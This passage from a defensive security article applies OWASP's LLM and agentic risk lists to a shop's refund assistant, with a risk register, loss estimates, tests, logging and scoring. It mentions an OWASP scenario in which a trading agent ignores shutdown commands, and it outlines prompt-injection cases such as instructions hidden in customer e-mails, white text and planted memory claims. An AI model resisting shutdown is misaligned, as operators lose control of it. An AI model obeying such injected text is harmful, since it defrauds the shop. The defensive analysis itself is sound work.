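The redesigned assistant is harder to classify. Its model has no tools, so by the first of these questions it is a component, but a wrong entry in the form can still make the refund service pay £38. A10 Networks, a company that sells network security products, bases the distinction on authority, meaning the credentials and permissions that an agent has and an attacker can inherit. The model in the new design has none but the refund service does, so the model looks like a component even though the application as a whole still acts. CyberSaint's rule avoids this difficulty because it covers the whole system. Both lists apply as soon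 as the system can call a tool, write to another system or hand work to another agent, so the shop would still need both.

Some entries on OWASP's LLM list, which covers components, also cross the line between its two lists. Excessive agency, now third on the LLM list, is about what a model can do with tools, so it hardly applies to a model without them. CyberSaint's summary that the list governs "what a model says" therefore leaves out one of the top three entries. CyberSaint also describes the list's time horizon as a single session, but Respan reports that the prompt injection entry covers injections that persist in memory. OWASP's advice to read both lists therefore makes more sense than choosing between them.

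The agentic list is still useful because it names some problems more precisely. The case of the customer who plants a claim of advance approval in March and uses it in June falls under prompt injection on the LLM list. The agentic list has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning (ASI06), which directs developers to check stored summaries. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) covers cases where an agent controls what a person sees before that person approves an action. An example would be an employee approving a bad refund after reading the model's convincing explanation, which would fall only indirectly under misinformation on the LLM list.

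But the agentic list also mixes different kinds of category. Goal hijack is an attack, while "cascading failures" (ASI08) describes how one bad decision spreads through connected agents, so a single incident can easily fall under both.

### Does a mixed list mislead people?

Mixing causes and effects in one list is hardest to defend when the list is also a ranking. Prompt injection may have caused some of the misinformation, so ranking one above the other may not be a meaningful comparison of their sizes. The ranking also can't show which to fix first, because a single change, such as replacing the payment key, might reduce the harm from both.

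Superblocks, which sells software for building internal business applications, misreads the ranking in a related way. It advises readers to test for the top two risks first because they "remain the highest-incidence risks by a wide margin." Prompt injection ranked first because of the vote, and by incident count it would not have made the top ten. Testing for it early may still be good advice for other reasons.

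OWASP's defenders can reply that the list is meant to make people aware of risks, not to classify them. For detailed checks, OWASP has the Application Security Verification Standard, which has roughly 350 requirements in 17 chapters, according to Respan. It is working on a similar standard for AI. A developer new to the subject is unlikely to start there. She will learn more from ten memorable names than from a perfectly consistent taxonomy, and mixing causes and effects in the list does her no harm.

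This is a good defence of the list as an introduction, but companies also use it for other purposes. CyberSaint writes that security testers now define their work by OWASP's codes, which it says makes results comparable between suppliers and between quarters. That is true only if the testers apply the same labelling rule. Suppose one supplier reports five findings because it gave the kettle e-mail five codes, and another reports two because it found two unrelated flaws. The shop would wrongly conclude that the first product had more problems. It could avoid this by asking both suppliers for a list of incidents, with the three questions answered for each.

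## From categories to controls in a deployed application

A risk register is a table that lists what could go wrong in a system, with a control and a responsible person for each risk. In the register below for the redesigned refund assistant, the first three columns come from the three categories. For prompt injection, the team asks what the model reads and who could have written it. For excessive agency, the team asks what the worst resulting action could be, and for misinformation, who would rely on the output.

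| Input and trust level | Worst action | Who relies on the output | Control | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's e-mail asking for a refund (untrusted) | Refund for goods that were never faulty | The refund service | One order per form, £50 limit, one automatic refund per customer every 90 days, £1,000 a day in total | False claims under £50 | Finance manager |
| Customer's e-mail asking about the policy (untrusted) | False promise or false refusal | The customer | Code writes the deadline, and an employee checks drafts that mention refunds, money or days | False drafts without those words | Customer service manager |
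| Policy folder (trusted while only employees can edit it) | Accurate answer from an outdated page | The customer, and the employee who checks drafts | Monthly review of every page | Changes between reviews | Customer service manager |
| Order record (trusted, except the delivery note) | One customer's details go to another | Whoever receives the reply | The tool returns only the sender's orders, without the note, and replies go to the stored address | Someone else can read the customer's mailbox | Database administrator |
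| Stored case record (untrusted, because the model chose the reason) | A later case starts from a wrong reason | Support staff and the model | The model must choose from a short list of reasons | A wrong reason stays until someone notices | Lead developer |
| Search tool from an outside supplier (untrusted) | False policy passages | The model | The tool runs on a machine with no other credentials, and a developer reviews updates | A harmful update that the review misses | Lead developer |

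Each owner should have the authority to change the control. The finance manager owns the first row because a developer can't decide how much fraud the shop will accept.

### What each control saves

The register doesn't show which control to improve first. For that, the shop can estimate its expected loss, which is the number of cases a month multiplied by the probability that one goes wrong and by the average cost when it does. All of these figures are invented:

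- Of 10,000 e-mails a month, ten contain an injection aimed at refunds. The model follows 20% of those that reach it. Each success costs £400 in the original design and at most £50 under the refund limits.
- Customers make 1,000 legitimate refund requests a month, 800 for £50 or less (£30 on average) and 200 for more (£120 on average). The model picks the wrong order in 2% of both groups, and the shop can't recover the money.
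- Under the limits, an employee approves each larger refund, which costs £1 in time. She misses 25% of the mistakes.
- False answers cost £600 a month, as calculated earlier. A check on drafts catches 70% of this loss and takes £250 of employees' time.
- An injection filter misses 10% of attacks. It also sends about 100 harmless e-mails to employees, at £2 each.

Without controls, injections cost 10 × 0.2 × £400 = £800 a month. Mistaken refunds cost 16 × £30 + 4 × £120 = £960. The table gives the monthly results for different sets of controls:

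| Controls | Injected refunds | Mistaken refunds | False answers | Employees' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £800 | £960 | £600 | £0 | £2,360 |
| Filter that misses 10% | £80 | £960 | £600 | £200 | £1,840 |
| Filter that misses 5% | £40 | £960 | £600 | £200 | £1,800 |
| Refund limits | £100 | £600 | £600 | £200 | £1,500 |
| Refund limits and the 10% filter | £10 | £600 | £600 | £400 | £1,610 |
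| Refund limits and the draft check | £100 | £600 | £180 | £450 | £1,330 |

If the shop already has the 10% filter, halving its miss rate saves £40 a month, while adding the refund limits saves £230. The limits help more because they also reduce the cost of ordinary mistakes, which the filter can't catch because they involve no injected text.

With the limits in place, the filter prevents £90 of losses but takes up £200 of employees' time. Each injected e-mail would cost the shop an average of £10 without the filter, which stops 90% of them, so the filter would pay for itself only if the shop received more than about 22 a month. The shop could still run the filter as an alarm, counting the e-mails it flags without holding them back.

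These conclusions depend on guesses, and the weakest is probably the number of injected e-mails. The table also leaves out leaks of customers' details, which are too rare for the shop to estimate from a few months of records. For a rare and serious harm like this, limiting the worst case makes more sense than calculating an average.

### When controls fail together

The calculation multiplies the filter's failure rate by the model's, as if the two were unrelated. In general, for two controls A and B,

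P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed)

If a filter misses 10% of attacks and an employee misses 25%, multiplying the two rates gives 2.5% of attacks getting past both, but the true figure could be as high as 10% if the employee misses the same attacks as the filter. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, for example, the testers did worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed.

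Controls can also fail together because they use the same data. The refund service and the code that writes the return deadline both take the delivery date from the order record. If the courier reports the wrong date, both will be wrong, and an employee who checks the draft against the order record will see no discrepancy. A second source, such as the customer's account of when the parcel came, would be more useful than a third check of the same record.

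Attacks can be related too. Suppose someone posts on a forum an e-mail that fools the original assistant's model, and 100 customers copy it over a weekend. If it works every time, the shop loses 100 × £400 = £40,000. A filter that misses 10% of attacks will probably catch nearly all of these e-mails or nearly none, because they have the same wording. The shop then has roughly a 90% chance of losing almost nothing and a 10% chance of losing £40,000, rather than a predictable loss of about £4,000.

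Under the redesign, automatic refunds that weekend can't exceed £2,000 in total, including refunds to honest customers. This limit holds however often the filter or the model fails, as long as the code that enforces it works.

### Tests before release

The three categories need different tests. For prompt injection, the shop should hide instructions in every untrusted input on the register, including the delivery notes that its code is supposed to remove, and record both what the model enters in the form and what the refund service pays. If it counts only payments, it could miss that a new model follows injections twice as often, because the refund service would still block most of the resulting refunds. Running the tests with each control alone and then with all of them also shows how often the controls fail together, so the shop doesn't have to assume that their failures are independent.

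OWASP offers FinBot, a practice environment in which people attack a simulated financial services application. It could teach the shop's developers how such attacks work, but it can't show how their own assistant would respond.

A permission review tests credentials directly, without the model. The tester uses the assistant's database account to try to change an order, and its mail token to try to read the mailbox. She then sends the refund service three separate requests, one for £51, one for an order delivered 31 days ago and one for another customer's order. She should also send two requests for the same customer at once, each valid alone, because both might pass the 90-day check before the service records either payment. Every request that breaks a rule should fail. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so a single success reveals a bug, whereas a single successful injection only contributes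 to an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

The review should also look for abilities that nobody meant to grant, like the access token that Cursor found at PocketOS. In its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), OWASP recommends a central inventory of all tools, with their capabilities, permissions and usage policies. Comparing the inventory with what is on the machine could reveal an old tool or a forgotten key.

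For misinformation, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025), a guide from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, recommends testing against hallucination benchmarks. These benchmarks help in choosing a model, but they contain no questions about the shop's returns policy, so the shop also needs its own test of 300 real customer questions.

Even that test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If six of the 300 answers are false, the measured error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The monthly cost of false answers, before the draft check, could be anywhere from about £220 to £1,300. Before it runs the test, the shop should decide what result it will accept, or it may be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

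OWASP recommends repeating an assessment after material changes, such as a new model, tool, memory store or outside integration, and when new kinds of attack appear. For example, if the shop adds suppliers' manuals to the documents the assistant searches, it needs a new row in the register and new factual tests, even if its code hardly changes.

### Logs and alerts

OWASP lists missing records of tool use among the main risks of agents. According to its scoring document, a useful record shows which agent called which tool, when, with what parameters and for what purpose. For the refund assistant, the shop could use these logs and alerts:

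| Category | What to log | When to alert someone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The text extracted from each e-mail, the form the model filled in, and any flag from the filter | The refund service refuses many more requests than usual, or several e-mails contain the same unusual sentence |
| Excessive agency | Every tool call and every use of a credential | Automatic refunds reach £600 before noon, or a tool or permission appears that isn't in the inventory |
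| Misinformation | Each reply, with the policy passage behind it and that passage's date | Complaints rise, or an employee finds too many false answers in a random sample |

The log should contain the extracted text as well as the original e-mail, because white text would be invisible in the original. Refused refund requests are also worth studying because, although they cost the shop nothing, they can show that the model has started to follow injections.

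False answers are harder to monitor because they look the same in the log as true ones, and someone has to read a sample to find them. If an employee checks 50 random replies a week and 2% of all replies are false, her sample will contain no false replies in about 36% of weeks (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). One week without a false reply is therefore weak evidence that the replies are accurate, and the shop should look at the results over several months.

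Logs can also create risks. They contain customers' personal details, so the shop should restrict access to them and delete them after a set time. If the shop uses a model to summarise the logs, the e-mails in them become untrusted input to that model.

An alert is useful only if someone can stop the assistant. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a trading agent ignores shutdown commands, and its operators have to disconnect it from the network by hand. The shop can avoid this by letting the finance manager disable the payment key, which stops all refunds whatever the model does.

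### OWASP's scoring system

AIVSS scores flaws in agents from 0 to 10. Its starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. In version 0.8, the assessor gives each of ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, and adds them up. With C for the CVSS score and F for this sum, the formula is

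AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation that the developer has validated.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but with F = 6.5 the result is

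2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1

which moves it from low to high severity. When the agent's features add this much, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. The shop's figures led to the same choice of refund limits over a better filter.

A rough calculation for the refund assistant shows how a redesign affects its score. If injected refunds have a CVSS score of 5.3 and the original assistant has F = 6, it scores 8.0 without mitigation, which counts as high. F is set at 6 because the assistant pays without approval, has broad tools and keeps its memory between cases. The redesign might reduce F to 4, and with strong mitigation the score would then be 4.8, or medium.

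The assessor's judgement of how strong the mitigation is limits the severity rating. A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so it cannot be rated high or critical, because high severity starts at 7.0. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out a critical rating, since that starts at 9.0. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

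OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The agent factors also leave out amounts of money, so a refund limit of £500 could get the same score as one of £50. A false answer that involves no attacker is hard to score, because a CVSS score depends partly on how an attacker would reach the flaw. The shop can put AIVSS scores in its register, as OWASP suggests, but they don't replace the estimates of loss.

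### The maturity framework

In June 2026, as part of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, OWASP published a framework for judging whether a company's oversight is adequate for the agents it runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes its two scales. The first sorts agents by kind into six levels, from AT0 (AI tools that employees use without approval) to AT5 (agents that a company builds itself). The second rates governance on four levels, from 0 (no formal recognition of the risks) to 3 (continuous oversight, with the ability to pause agents).

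A company places itself on both scales. If its governance is too weak for its agents, it can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agents' permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, said most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them.

The refund assistant is at AT5 because the shop built it. The register has named owners, and employees approve larger refunds, so the shop meets some requirements for governance level 2. However, that level also requires formal policies that take account of regulations. The shop's redesign is an example of reducing permissions. The new assistant can do much less damage than the original, but both are at AT5, so the scale for kinds of agent doesn't show this improvement.

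### Official guidance and the nine frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) is part of the Australian government's Information Security Manual. Its control ISM-1923 requires that the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications "are mitigated" when developers build such applications.

The control doesn't specify which edition of the list applies or how much mitigation is enough. It dates from June 2024, when the list still had an entry on overreliance rather than misinformation. A developer could therefore have satisfied the control by warning users not to trust the model too much, without testing whether the model's answers were true.

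Other official and industry documents rely less on the list. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which accompanies a voluntary code, includes it among its references. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* advises companies to include guidance from the list in their audit policies and to review those policies at least once a year.

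Companies that already follow another framework can use the 2026 edition's appendix, which relates the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including AIVSS, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Invicti reports that the appendix replaces the links that used to follow each entry and specifies which version of each framework OWASP used. If the shop's insurer asks about the NIST framework, for example, the shop can use the appendix to find the relevant parts without starting a second register.

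It is much harder to tell whether the list makes applications safer. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours, but downloads and citations measure only interest. Comparing companies that use the list with those that don't could also mislead, because careful companies are more likely to adopt it and might have had fewer incidents anyway. A better study would randomly assign similar development teams to work with or without the list, then have outsiders attack each application and check its answers.

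Awareness of a risk may not be enough to prevent it. In David C's account, SQL injection became rare only after safer defaults spread. A list of risks might encourage toolmakers to adopt such defaults, but developers would then benefit whether or not they had read the list.

### A ranking is a poor checklist

Companies sell or give away templates that turn the list into a form. Aona AI's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Security Checklist*, based on the 2025 edition, covers all ten risks with review items, evidence requirements and a summary scorecard. It marks each item as relevant to teams that build applications, teams that buy them, or both. A form like this can help a small company get started, and asking for evidence is better than asking for a yes or no.

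A scorecard can hide important differences between controls. A shop that limits automatic refunds to £1,000 a day and one that limits them to £100,000 could both be marked as having rate limits. A team working through the list in order might also spend most of its time on prompt injection because it comes first, regardless of what its application does.

In the shop's invented figures, prompt injection causes the smallest of the three losses once the refund limits are in place, at £100 a month. False answers and mistaken refunds each cost £600 a month, even though misinformation is seventh on OWASP's list. The order would differ for other applications. A medical chatbot with no tools might have a severe misinformation problem and almost no excessive agency, while a coding agent with a production token could do its worst damage in a single action.

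The list is more useful for finding risks than for ranking them. The shop's register covers only three of the ten entries, so its developers should check whether each of the other seven could apply to the assistant. They would probably need to add a row for unbounded consumption, because no existing control stops a flood of long e-mails from running up the bill for model calls.
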